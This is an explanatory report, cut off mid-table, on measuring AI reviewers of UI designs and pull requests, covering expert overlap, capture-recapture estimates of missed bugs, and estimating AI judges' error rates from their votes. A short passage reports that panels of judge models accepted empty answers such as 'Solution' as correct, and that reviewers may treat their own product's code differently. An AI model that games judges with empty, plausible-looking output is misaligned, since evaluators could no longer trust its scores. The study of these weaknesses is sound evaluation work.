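*Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest study. GPT-4 worked from a text description of each element's position, size, colour and wording, without images of the screens. Six experts reviewed each design. Together they found far more problems than GPT-4, but the average expert working alone had a recall of 34%, slightly below GPT-4's 38%. The experts had higher precision, at 83% against GPT-4's 60%.

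Designers rated 52% of GPT-4's suggestions on the original designs as accurate. They then revised the screens using its advice and ran it again, and the share fell to 39% in later rounds. As in code review, precision falls when fewer real problems remain.

In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots of an apartment-rental app and a language-learning app. It found 73% and 77% of the known problems, compared with 57% and 63% for five experts combined. But 95 of its 279 distinct findings were not problems, while the experts had 9 such findings out of 156. For example, GPT-4 criticised the phone's Wi-Fi icon and mistook a banner for a button.

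Cosmetic problems accounted for two thirds of GPT-4's lead over the experts. GPT-4 found nine of the 14 catastrophic problems, and the experts found ten. Of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, GPT-4 found six and the experts found 11. The answer key has the same weakness as ReviewBench's, because GPT-4's recall was measured against a list that combined its own findings with those of the experts and five research assistants. The table gives a range for the overlap because the published totals are consistent with anything from 85 to 147 shared problems.

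*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) found much less overlap. It compared GPT-4o's review of a Brazilian website about mining with 66 problems that three experts had found earlier. GPT-4o produced 111 findings, but 43 were repeats, which left 68. Guerino and colleagues judged 27 of these 68 to be false. They report a false-positive share of 24%, which is 27 out of 111, but the 111 includes repeats and the 27 does not. The consistent figure is 27 out of 68, or 40%.

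Some of the 14 matches between GPT-4o and the experts are loose. For example, GPT-4o's "dense side menu without clear organization" counts as a match for an expert's remark that the filters by region make no sense. If a stricter judge accepted only seven matches, the overlap would fall from 15% to 7%. The reviewers also worked from different material. GPT-4o saw 20 still images, so it could only guess what happened after a click, and nine of its 27 false findings were such guesses.

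These models are old, and current ones would probably do better, especially at reading images. But *PerceptUI* (2026) found that designers' open-ended critiques were still stronger than those from every language-model method it tried on UICrit, a collection of expert comments on mobile screens.

Agreement is much higher when everyone answers the same questions. In *LiveEvalBench* (2026), an AI tester judged web pages on set criteria, such as visual quality and ease of interaction, and matched the majority of human judges 85.7% of the time. Kappa can also be used here because the list of items is fixed. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) used it to compare three runs of GPT-4o that checked websites' code against Nielsen's principles. Any two runs agreed on 82–85% of items, with a kappa of about 0.5.

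Fixed criteria make a review easier to measure but narrower, since a reviewer gets no credit for finding a problem outside the criteria. They also don't guarantee that people will agree. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) proposes explicit rules for AI audits of websites, but says a later study must still measure how much human raters agree.

### Mistakes or partial coverage?

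Overlap can be low because reviewers list false problems or because they notice different real ones. In the example with lists of 10 and 8, the reviewers share 3 problems and 12 appear on only one list. If those 12 are all mistakes, the reviewers' precision is 30% and 38%. If all 12 are real, both reviewers have perfect precision. Any-two agreement is 20% in both cases.

Partial coverage alone can produce very low agreement. Suppose two reviewers never make a mistake, and each finds any given problem with probability p, independently of the other. Their expected agreement is about

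p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

In Zhong and colleagues' study, the average expert found 18% of the rental app's problems. Two reviewers who each found a random 18%, and reported no false problems, would agree on only about 10% of their combined list. The experts' results look like this kind of partial coverage. Five people who each found a random 18% of the problems would together find about 63%, and the five experts found 57%. For the language app, the same calculation gives 61%, and the experts found 63%. Mistakes can't explain much of the experts' disagreement, since the researchers judged 94% of their findings to be valid.

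Only some of the problems that AI critics report and experts don't are real. In Duan and colleagues' study, 34 of GPT-4's 63 suggestions matched nothing the experts had found, and designers considered nine of those 34 (26%) helpful. In Guerino and colleagues' study, 54 of GPT-4o's findings matched none of the experts', and the researchers accepted 27 of them (50%). A finding that only the AI makes is therefore much less reliable than one that experts share, but a team that discarded all the AI-only findings would miss some real problems.

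These percentages depend on raters who knew the findings came from an AI. Guerino and colleagues also took the experts' 66 findings from an earlier publication and didn't check them the same way. The raters' verdicts can also look arbitrary. They accepted "lack of action confirmation" as a problem but rejected "lack of confirmation of actions", presumably because the two concerned different parts of the site. They also accepted GPT-4o's claim that maps load slowly, which can't be seen in a still image.

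A fairer method would be to have new people rate the findings blind, with the AI's and the experts' findings mixed together and rewritten in a uniform style. Without the rewriting, style could reveal the source, because Guerino and colleagues found that experts gave more detail and sometimes phrased problems as questions, while GPT-4o was brief and direct. Low overlap mainly reflects partial coverage if raters accept most of the findings that only one reviewer made, and mistakes if they reject most of them.

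Adding reviewers can also help show whether a list of problems is complete. If many real problems remain undiscovered, a new reviewer should find some of them. Zhong and colleagues later ran Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same two apps. The models added 43 findings, none of which the researchers judged to be real problems. That suggests the list was nearly complete, at least for problems that such models can detect in screenshots. But similar models may overlook the same problems, and researchers who already have a list of 246 may be reluctant to accept another.

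If tests with real users measure what users do, they provide evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. If an evaluator only watches the session and lists problems, the results are still subject to the evaluator effect. A team could instead fix a reported problem in one version of the screen, randomly assign users to the old or new version, and compare the share who finish a task in each group. If the fix raised the completion rate from 70% to 80%, the team would need about 290 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team could do this for a few important findings but not for hundreds, and it could easily miss a small problem.

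AI models aren't yet an adequate substitute for those users. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared people's first clicks on a screen with GPT's predictions, using 12 tests from real projects with 3,431 responses. The two patterns differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and the tests may have been too small to reveal a difference in the rest.

These experiments all concern what appears on a screen. A team could also measure any-two agreement and run blind ratings on reviews of architecture documents, but checking the findings against reality would be harder. A load test might show whether a database will be too slow, but a claim that two services will be difficult to change separately may take years to prove right or wrong. By then, the team may have changed the design for other reasons.

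### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Blind rating treats each finding as either valid or not. When Duan and colleagues had three designers rate the accuracy of the same suggestions, agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa was 0.11). Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, but some suggestions have no single right answer. One was to add text labels to a group of icons to make them more user-friendly. A designer could reasonably accept this because labels make icons clearer, or reject it because they add clutter.

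*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when several ratings can be correct. Most studies use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one answer. The paper instead proposes letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. It calls these selections a response set, which for a yes-or-no question can be "yes", "no" or both.

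Forcing designers to call every finding valid or invalid can make a worse AI judge look better. Suppose they consider 45 of 100 findings clearly valid, 25 clearly invalid and 30 open to either verdict, but reject all 30 open ones when forced to choose. Judge A also rejects those 30 but gets 10 of the 70 clear cases wrong, so it matches the designers on 90 findings. Judge B gets every clear case right but accepts the 30 open ones, so it matches them on only 70.

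| | Agreement under forced choice | Verdicts that designers consider reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 70% | 100% |

A team that relied on forced choice would pick Judge A, although Judge B never gives an unreasonable verdict. The 20-point gap arises only because Judge B and the designers resolve open cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Judges selected using standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

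Response sets also let a team report a design reviewer's precision more honestly. In the example, 45% of the findings are clearly valid and another 30% are arguable, so precision is 45% or 75% depending on whether arguable findings count. More raters wouldn't close that gap, because an arguable finding has two reasonable answers, not one hidden correct answer that the designers are unsure about. However, raters can avoid difficult decisions by selecting both answers every time, which makes every judge look perfect. A team that uses response sets should therefore publish how often raters chose both and ask those raters to explain why each answer is reasonable.

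## GitHub Copilot's parallel reviewers: estimating what all of them missed

When two careful reviewers list different real problems, there are probably others that neither found. If they reviewed the same material separately, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many. GitHub's Copilot now sends ordinary pull requests to several AI reviewers that review the same code separately.

GitHub described the design around 1 December 2026, and Help Net Security reports how Copilot's three tiers combine the reviewers' findings. Lite uses four reviewers, groups their reports of the same issue, and posts a comment if enough of them flagged it. Balanced uses three reviewers, and another AI reviewer checks their findings. Max uses eight reviewers across three models, and another reviewer checks and combines their findings. This checker can open files outside the change. In one of GitHub's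 examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled that case, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

Anthropic's Code Review works similarly. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the tool posts only the findings that get enough votes.

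GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments that pointed to real issues | Under 75% | 75% | Under 75% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
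| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Max ran on different pull requests, so part of its lead may come from the code it reviewed. The tiers will be even harder to compare in daily use. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced a new setting in November, called Adaptive, that picks a tier based on how complex and risky a change is. Where teams turn it on, Max will review mostly difficult changes and Lite mostly easy ones, so Lite could have higher recall even if it isn't the better reviewer.

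The figures also allow a rough estimate of what the extra recall costs. Balanced posts just over one comment per review and 75% of them are right, so it finds about 0.8 real issues per review. If that is 61% of the total, the average pull request has about 1.3 issues and Balanced misses about 0.5. Moving from Lite to Balanced would then cost about $20 per additional issue found, and moving from Balanced to Max nearly $90. The second figure is probably too high, since Max's reviews produced about twice as many findings and its pull requests may have had more issues to find, but even $90 would be a low price for finding a serious bug.

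Voting removes false alarms, but it also removes some real bugs. Suppose each of Lite's four reviewers independently has a 50% chance of noticing a certain bug and a 10% chance of making a certain false claim, and that a finding needs two votes to be published. At least one reviewer notices the bug 94% of the time, but two or more notice it only 69% of the time. Requiring two votes also lowers the chance of publishing the false claim from 34% to 5%. Studying the overlap between reviewers therefore requires their separate lists from before the vote, because the published review leaves out bugs that only one of them found.

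Mixing models can raise recall. On ReviewBench, combining GPT-6.1 Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 increased the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%. This reduced the number of missed bugs by about an eighth, but the combination still missed a third of the critical bugs in the answer key.

In another test, adding a second reviewer made almost no difference. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.503 for two parallel reviewers on SWE-PRBench and 0.495 for one. In a different set-up, where the agents respond to each other, rewriting the prompts raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533. But under this scoring, a reviewer gets no credit for finding bugs that people missed.

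### How GitHub estimates recall in production

A benchmark has an answer key, but the 1.4 million pull requests did not. Help Net Security reports that GitHub measures production recall through how much additional human review is still needed, without giving a formula. The 57%, 61% and 67% presumably come from this measure or something close to it. One plausible version would be

recall = issues Copilot raised / (issues Copilot raised + issues people raised afterwards).

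Suppose some pull requests contain 100 issues and Copilot finds 60. If careful human reviewers then find 20 of the other 40, this formula gives 60/80, or 75%. If they skim the code and find only five, it gives 60/65, or 92%. True recall is 60% in both cases. The denominator leaves out issues that nobody finds, as it does in OpenHands' recall figure, so the result rises when people review less carefully. This is a real risk because people often add nothing after an AI review.

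The difference in recall between two groups in the same experiment is more trustworthy than either group's recall figure. In one such comparison, combining several runs of a model increased measured production recall by 13.6% and cost 8% less per review. If people read the code equally carefully in both groups, the improvement is probably real even if both recall figures are too high. It could be misleading if a more thorough-looking review made people less careful.

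GitHub could avoid some of this by hiding Copilot's comments from human reviewers on a random sample of pull requests until the reviewers had written their own. The two lists would then be independent, and their overlap would help estimate how many issues both Copilot and the reviewers had missed.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch another group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that a larger share of tagged animals in the second group suggests a smaller population. The method also works for software bugs, which don't need tagging because two reviewers' lists already show which bugs they both found.

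Suppose reviewer A finds 20 real bugs, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 bugs, so B's recall is about 50%. B's 15 bugs are therefore about half of all the bugs, and the total is about 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25, which leaves about five that neither of them saw.

In general, let A find a share a of the N bugs and B find a share b. If finding a bug is equally likely for B whether or not A found it, we expect A to find aN bugs, B to find bN, and both to find abN. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N. With n_A and n_B for the numbers found and m for the number shared, the estimate is

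N = n_A × n_B / m.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It has the same form as the bug-seeding formula, with A's findings in place of the planted bugs. Because these bugs occurred naturally, there is no question of whether they are realistic. The estimate also gives each reviewer's recall, here 67% for A and 50% for B. There is no sign that GitHub applies it to Copilot, but the separate lists from Copilot's reviewers are the kind of data it requires.

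With so few bugs, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the total in this example runs from about 26 to 42, so from 1 to 17 bugs could remain. The estimate also depends on deciding which findings are the same, which people do inconsistently. If a stricter judge accepted 8 matches rather than 10, the estimated total would be 37.5 and about 10 bugs would remain. If a more lenient one accepted 12, the total would be 25 and 2 would remain.

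If the lists share nothing, the formula divides by zero. A common correction, Chapman's, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to two AI review tools, one of which found nothing and the other 12 defects. When one reviewer finds nothing, the formula always returns the other's count, so the estimate is 12, implying that no defects remain, however many both tools missed. If the first tool had found three defects, all different from those 12, the estimate would have been 51. When two lists don't overlap, *Crowdtesting* (2018) instead estimates the total as n_A + n_B. This also implies that no defects remain, although a complete lack of overlap usually suggests that many do.

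### Software inspections since 1992

Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories brought capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, using it on design documents before anyone had written the code. Several reviewers read a document separately to prepare for a meeting, and the overlap between the faults they found gave an estimate of how many remained. A team could then decide whether to inspect the document again.

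Later evaluations were less encouraging about small teams. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared the estimates of several capture-recapture models with the number of defects known to be in inspected documents. With fewer than about four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. In 2001, Khaled El Emam and Oliver Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections and found that the estimates still led to better decisions than never reinspecting anything. Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, but beating it may be enough for a team that only wants to know which changes to review again.

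### When reviewers find the same easy bugs

The estimates tend to be too low because some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a codebase has 20 easy bugs and 30 hard ones. Two reviewers work independently, and each has an 80% chance of finding any easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 16 easy bugs and three hard ones, or 19 in total. Both find about 13 of the same bugs, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 19 × 19 / 13.1, or about 28 bugs. The reviewers have found about 25 different bugs, so the estimate implies that about three remain, when the actual number is about 25.

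The two lists contain no sign of the mistake. A finds mostly easy bugs, so the share of those bugs that B also found overstates B's recall on the rest. B appears to find 69% of the bugs but actually finds 38%.

If reviewers specialise, the bias can go the other way and make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 15 memory bugs and 15 logic bugs. Reviewer A finds 80% of the memory bugs and 20% of the logic bugs, and reviewer B does the opposite. Each finds 15 bugs and they share about five, so the estimate is about 47 when the true total is 30. A team that tells one AI reviewer to look for security problems and another to look for performance problems could easily get this result.

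*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares several statistical models for these differences. The simplest, M0, assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and every tester equally good. Mh lets bugs differ in difficulty, and Mth lets both bugs and testers differ. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate lets the two reviewers differ in ability but assumes that all bugs are equally hard for a given reviewer to find.

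With more than two reviewers, a team can count how many bugs only one reviewer found (f₁) and how many exactly two found (f₂). If many bugs are on only one list, there are probably many on none. For t reviewers who found D different bugs, the statistician Anne Chao's estimator is

N = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2f₂).

Another option is the jackknife, which Kenneth Burnham and Scott Overton developed for animal populations in the 1970s and Briand and colleagues recommended for inspections. It asks how many bugs would disappear from the combined list if one reviewer had not taken part. On average the answer is f₁/t. The jackknife scales that loss up to estimate how many bugs are still missing:

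N = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁.

The table shows roughly what each estimator would give for the 20 easy and 30 hard bugs if every reviewer had the same abilities as the first two.

| Independent reviewers | Different bugs found | Chao's estimate | Jackknife estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 37 | 37 | 50 |
| 8 | 37 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

With two reviewers, Chao's formula does no better than Lincoln–Petersen because they find few of the hard bugs. With eight, enough hard bugs appear on only one or two lists to show that all the reviewers missed others. Copilot's Max tier has eight reviewers, but they run on only three models, so their lists vary less than those of eight independent reviewers would.

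The choice of estimator can matter a lot when the counts are small. *Effective Automated Decision Support* gives an example in which six batches of test reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of the bugs appear in only one batch, and two appear in exactly two. The paper's Mth estimator gives a total of 24 bugs, while the formulas above give 22 and 18. The estimated number of bugs still unseen is therefore 12, 10 or 6.

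None of these methods can count bugs that no reviewer could find, and some kernel bugs in Sashiko's replay may be of this kind. If a codebase had 20 more such bugs, the reviewers' lists and the estimates would not change. Chao's figure is therefore best treated as a lower limit. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the same approach to deciding when to stop searching for relevant documents. There, as in code review, a low estimate leads people to stop too early.

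### False findings make the total look too large

All the examples so far include only real bugs. If nobody checks the lists first, false findings make them longer without adding much overlap. Let P_A and P_B be the reviewers' precision. If they share no false findings, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate comes out at about

N / (P_A × P_B).

If both reviewers have a precision of 75%, the estimate is 78% too high. In the example with A and B, A would list about 27 findings instead of 20, and B would list 20 instead of 15. They would still share 10, so the estimated total would be 54 instead of 30. The two lists would contain 37 different findings, so the reviewers would seem to have missed 17 bugs instead of five.

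The 75% is Balanced's figure after its checker removed the weakest findings, so the individual reviewers' lists are probably worse. If several reviewers make the same false claim, the inflation is smaller, but the total includes a problem that doesn't exist. False findings can also cancel out the bias from easy bugs, so a team might get a plausible total by coincidence, and that total could change when the reviewer's precision improves.

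People therefore have to check every distinct finding before calculating the overlap. In this example that means 37 findings, or about nine hours at 15 minutes each. A checker may be more sceptical of a bug that only one reviewer reported, and wrongly rejecting such bugs makes the estimated total too small. If the checker rejected four of the 10 real bugs that only A found, the estimate would fall from 30 to 24, fewer than the 25 real bugs that A and B had found. Hiding from the checker how many reviewers reported each finding would reduce this risk.

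### Why a second run of the same model is a poor second reviewer

Running the same model twice is the easiest way to get two lists, but both runs tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose a codebase has 50 bugs and a model can notice 20 of them, each with a 75% chance on any run. It never notices the other 30. Two runs find 15 bugs each and share about 11, so the estimated total is 20. Together they have found about 19 different bugs, so only one seems to remain when there are actually 31.

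The estimate of 20 is roughly right for a different quantity, the number of bugs this model could find with unlimited runs. Knowing that limit can be useful, because if ten more runs add almost nothing, a team should spend its money on a different kind of reviewer. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) combines the findings of repeated independent readings to estimate such a limit, and reports the false-positive rate beside every recall figure.

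GitHub used this reasoning in Rubber Duck, an experimental feature in which a second model criticises a coding agent's work. When the agent runs on a Claude model, the critic is GPT-5.4, because a model from another family may notice errors that the first consistently misses. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that adding the critic to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on a coding benchmark. The article gives no result for a second Claude model as the critic, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using a different family. Models from different companies also miss some of the same errors.

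A person is probably a better second reviewer for this purpose, particularly one who can run the code. The estimate needs many pull requests because Copilot usually posts only one or two comments on each. Suppose a team has people review 200 random pull requests without seeing Copilot's comments, then checks all the findings. Copilot finds 156 real issues, the people find 104, and 62 of these are found by both. The estimated total is about 260, with a 95% interval of roughly 235 to 300, so Copilot's recall is between 52% and 66%. At half an hour per pull request, the reviews alone would take 100 hours.

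Pooling pull requests brings back the problem of unequal difficulty, since a bug in a five-line change is easier to find than one in a 500-line change. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) analyses the bias and variance of the two-inspector method when the aim is a defect rate across many items. The team could estimate totals for small and large changes separately and add them, which would remove some of the bias but leave fewer bugs in each group to estimate from. Within each group, people and AI reviewers would still both be more likely to notice the easy bugs, so the true total would be above 260 and Copilot's recall would be lower than the estimate.

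## Panels of AI judges: estimating error rates from votes alone

Capture-recapture still requires people to check every distinct finding. A team could instead ask several AI judges to vote on whether each finding is valid. Some votes will be wrong, and correcting a single judge's mistakes requires a sample labelled by people. With several judges, a team can sometimes estimate each judge's error rate without labels, from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among them.

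The methods come from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated the error rates of individual doctors when nobody knew the patients' true condition. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solved a similar problem for pairs of tests.

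### Counting equations and unknowns

Let θ be the share of findings that are valid. A judge accepts a valid finding with probability s, its sensitivity, and an invalid one with probability f, which is one minus its specificity. If the judges' errors are unrelated once a finding's validity is fixed (conditional independence), the share of findings that two judges both accept is

θ·s₁·s₂ + (1 − θ)·f₁·f₂.

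Every other combination of votes has a similar equation. Two judges can produce four combinations, but the shares add up to 100%, so only three of the equations are independent. There are five unknowns (θ and two rates for each judge), so many different answers fit the same votes. For example, suppose that out of 100 findings, both judges accept 50, both reject 30, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. If the second judge is always right, the first has a sensitivity of 50/60, or 83%, and a specificity of 30/40, or 75%. If the first judge is always right, the second has those rates.

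Hui and Walter solve this by applying the same two tests to a second group with a different base rate. If each test's error rates are the same in both groups, the second group adds three equations but only one unknown, its base rate. This gives six equations for six unknowns.

The algebra is short if the two judges are equally good. Let m be the share of findings that each judge accepts and j the share that both accept. Then

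j = (s + f)·m − s·f.

Subtracting this equation for one set of findings from the same equation for the other gives

s + f = (j₁ − j₂) / (m₁ − m₂).

Suppose each judge accepts 48% of the findings in one project, and both judges accept 34.8%. In a second project, the figures are 76% and 65.6%. Then s + f is 1.1 and s·f is 0.18, so each judge accepts 90% of valid findings (s = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (f = 0.2). The share of findings that are valid is 40% in the first project and 80% in the second. If the two shares were equal, the acceptance rates m₁ and m₂ would also be equal, and the formula for s + f would divide by zero.

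Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Another study had tried both tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is good evidence that the method can work, at least for estimating the miss rates of two accurate tests in very different groups.

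Assuming that error rates stay the same is riskier for code review. Suppose the second set of findings comes from an improved reviewer whose remaining mistakes are more plausible, so that each judge accepts 40% of its invalid findings instead of 20%. The equations still have a solution, but that solution puts the improved reviewer's precision at 91% when the true precision is 80%.

A third judge removes the need for a second set. Three judges can produce eight combinations of votes, which gives seven free quantities for seven unknowns. Four judges give 15 free quantities for nine unknowns, and a team can use the six spare quantities to test whether the model fits.

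### From votes to error rates

No simple formula works in general for three or more judges, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the judges' error rates.

| Judges that accept | Findings | Chance of being valid: majority vote | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 225 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
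| A and B | 105 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| A and C | 105 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| B and C | 65 | 100% | 68% | 38% |
| Only A | 65 | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Only B | 105 | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| Only C | 105 | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| None | 225 | 0% | 1% | 2% |

The algorithm needs a first guess at which findings are valid, and the majority vote is a convenient one. It labels 500 findings valid and 500 invalid. The maximisation step treats these labels as true and counts each judge's errors. Judge A accepted 435 of the 500 findings labelled valid, so its estimated sensitivity is 87%. Judges B and C each accepted 395, or 79%. In this example, each judge's specificity equals its sensitivity.

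The expectation step uses these rates to update the chance that each finding is valid. Take a finding that only B and C accept. The probability that it is valid, A is wrong and the others are right is 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.041. The probability that it is invalid, A is right and the others are wrong is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.019. Given these votes, the chance that the finding is valid is therefore 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.019), or about 68%.

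The next maximisation step counts that finding as 0.68 of a valid one and 0.32 of an invalid one. B's and C's rates fall to 74%, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and here it takes dozens of rounds. The final rates are 90% for A and 70% for B and C. These are correct, because the table contains the votes that judges with those rates would produce on average. A's vote now outweighs the other two combined, so a finding that only B and C accept is probably invalid.

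The same votes also fit an answer with every label reversed, in which A accepts 10% of valid findings and 90% of invalid ones. Hui and Walter's equations have the same ambiguity, since they don't determine whether s is 0.9 or 0.2. To choose between the two answers, a team has to assume that the judges accept valid findings more often than invalid ones. Starting the algorithm from the majority vote usually leads it to the answer that fits this assumption.

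AI judges don't always meet this condition. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*). None of the seven did better than chance on the harder of two question sets when they couldn't see a reference answer.

The estimates can also be imprecise when one kind of item is rare. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) analysed three radiologists' readings of 1,692 chest X-rays from asbestos workers. They estimated that about 5% of the men had the abnormality, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The standard errors of these miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points because there were only about 90 cases. A team whose reviewer makes few invalid findings would have the same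 difficulty estimating its judges' specificity.

### When two judges share a blind spot

Conditional independence is often false for language models. Suppose 500 of 1,000 findings are valid, and 200 of the 500 invalid ones say a check is missing when the program makes it in another file. Judges A and B use the same model and see only the changed lines, so they both accept all 200. They each accept 90% of the valid findings and 10% of the other 300 invalid ones, and their errors on these two groups are independent. Judge C can open other files, and it accepts 90% of valid findings and 10% of invalid ones of either kind.

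| | True value | Estimate from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that are valid | 50% | 75% |
| A and B, sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| A and B, specificity | 54% | 98% |
| C, sensitivity | 90% | 63% |
| C, specificity | 90% | 90% |

The method treats the 200 shared mistakes as valid findings that C missed, so A and B look excellent and C, the best judge, looks poor. The estimates reproduce the votes exactly, so they give no sign of the error. A majority vote wouldn't help either, because A and B outvote C.

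Walter and Irwig warned that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Their second radiologist appeared the least accurate, but they acknowledged that the first and third may have shared errors. Errors can also coincide without similar training, because some cases are hard for everyone.

A fourth judge makes it possible to test for shared errors, but Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss them. A bad fit doesn't prove that errors are shared, because it can have other causes. If all the judges accept the same false claims, their votes on those claims look the same as votes on valid findings, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes won't help.

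### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Large panels of AI judges are wrong more often than independent errors would easily explain. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combined the votes of 17 judges on two benchmarks. The majority disagreed with people's preferences on 34% of items from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For equally accurate judges making independent mistakes to produce these results, each would have to be wrong about 45% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 41% on MMLU. More likely, many judges were wrong about the same items. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors may reflect differences in taste, but that explanation doesn't apply to MMLU.

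Judges on a panel can share a weakness. In *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a panel of small models judged responses that contained no answer, only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Although the judges could see the correct answer for comparison, the majority accepted these empty responses 44% to 67% of the time, depending on the phrase. Newer and larger models may be harder to fool, but a code-review judge could similarly accept findings that merely look well argued.

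Judges may also treat their own model's work differently. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) provides relevant but inconclusive evidence. It identifies 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In about 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Three of the four reviewers compared left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own product's pull requests than on others'. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on others'. The fourth, Codex, showed almost no difference.

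This doesn't mean the three products are stricter with their own code. The extra comments were concentrated in a small share of pull requests, and the two groups may have differed in size, language and project. The number of comments also doesn't show how many were right or how many bugs the reviewer missed. Two products can use the same underlying model, and one product can use several, so this isn't a comparison between a model and its rivals. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they couldn't test for shared blind spots because they knew neither the models nor the true bugs. They propose planting known bugs and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related one or an unrelated one.

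Earlier research suggests that language models may favour text that resembles their own. If a judge is lenient towards its own model's findings, its error rates differ between reviewers. So if a judge is related to one of two reviewers, a team using Hui and Walter's method should not use those reviewers' findings as the two sets.

A team that only wants to rank reviewers by precision can make weaker assumptions. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that with yes-or-no verdicts and enough data, one judge is sufficient if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every reviewer. The judge's acceptance rate is f + θ·(s − f), where θ is the reviewer's precision and s and f are the judge's rates of accepting correct and incorrect findings. This rate rises with θ, so the most precise reviewer gets the highest rate even if s and f are unknown. If judges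 may treat their own model's work differently, two judges and four competing reviewers are enough.

Vossler and colleagues show that votes with three or more levels, such as low, medium and high severity, don't generally determine the ranking. Even with yes-or-no verdicts, the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful if better reviewers' mistakes are more plausible. Vossler and colleagues exclude judges from the same model family as the system being judged.

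### Allowing for shared bias

CARE tries to separate the quality of an item from the biases that judges share. It first measures how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then explains these relationships with a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges at once, plus a few direct links between particular judges. One hidden factor should be quality, and the others might be a preference for long or technical text. For yes-or-no votes, CARE sorts the judges into three groups that seem roughly independent of one another, then applies the reasoning used for three independent judges.

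Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges on 12 benchmarks, none of them about code review. The table shows the share of correct decisions on the six benchmarks with two possible answers. The CARE results in it come from the version for two-answer votes.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
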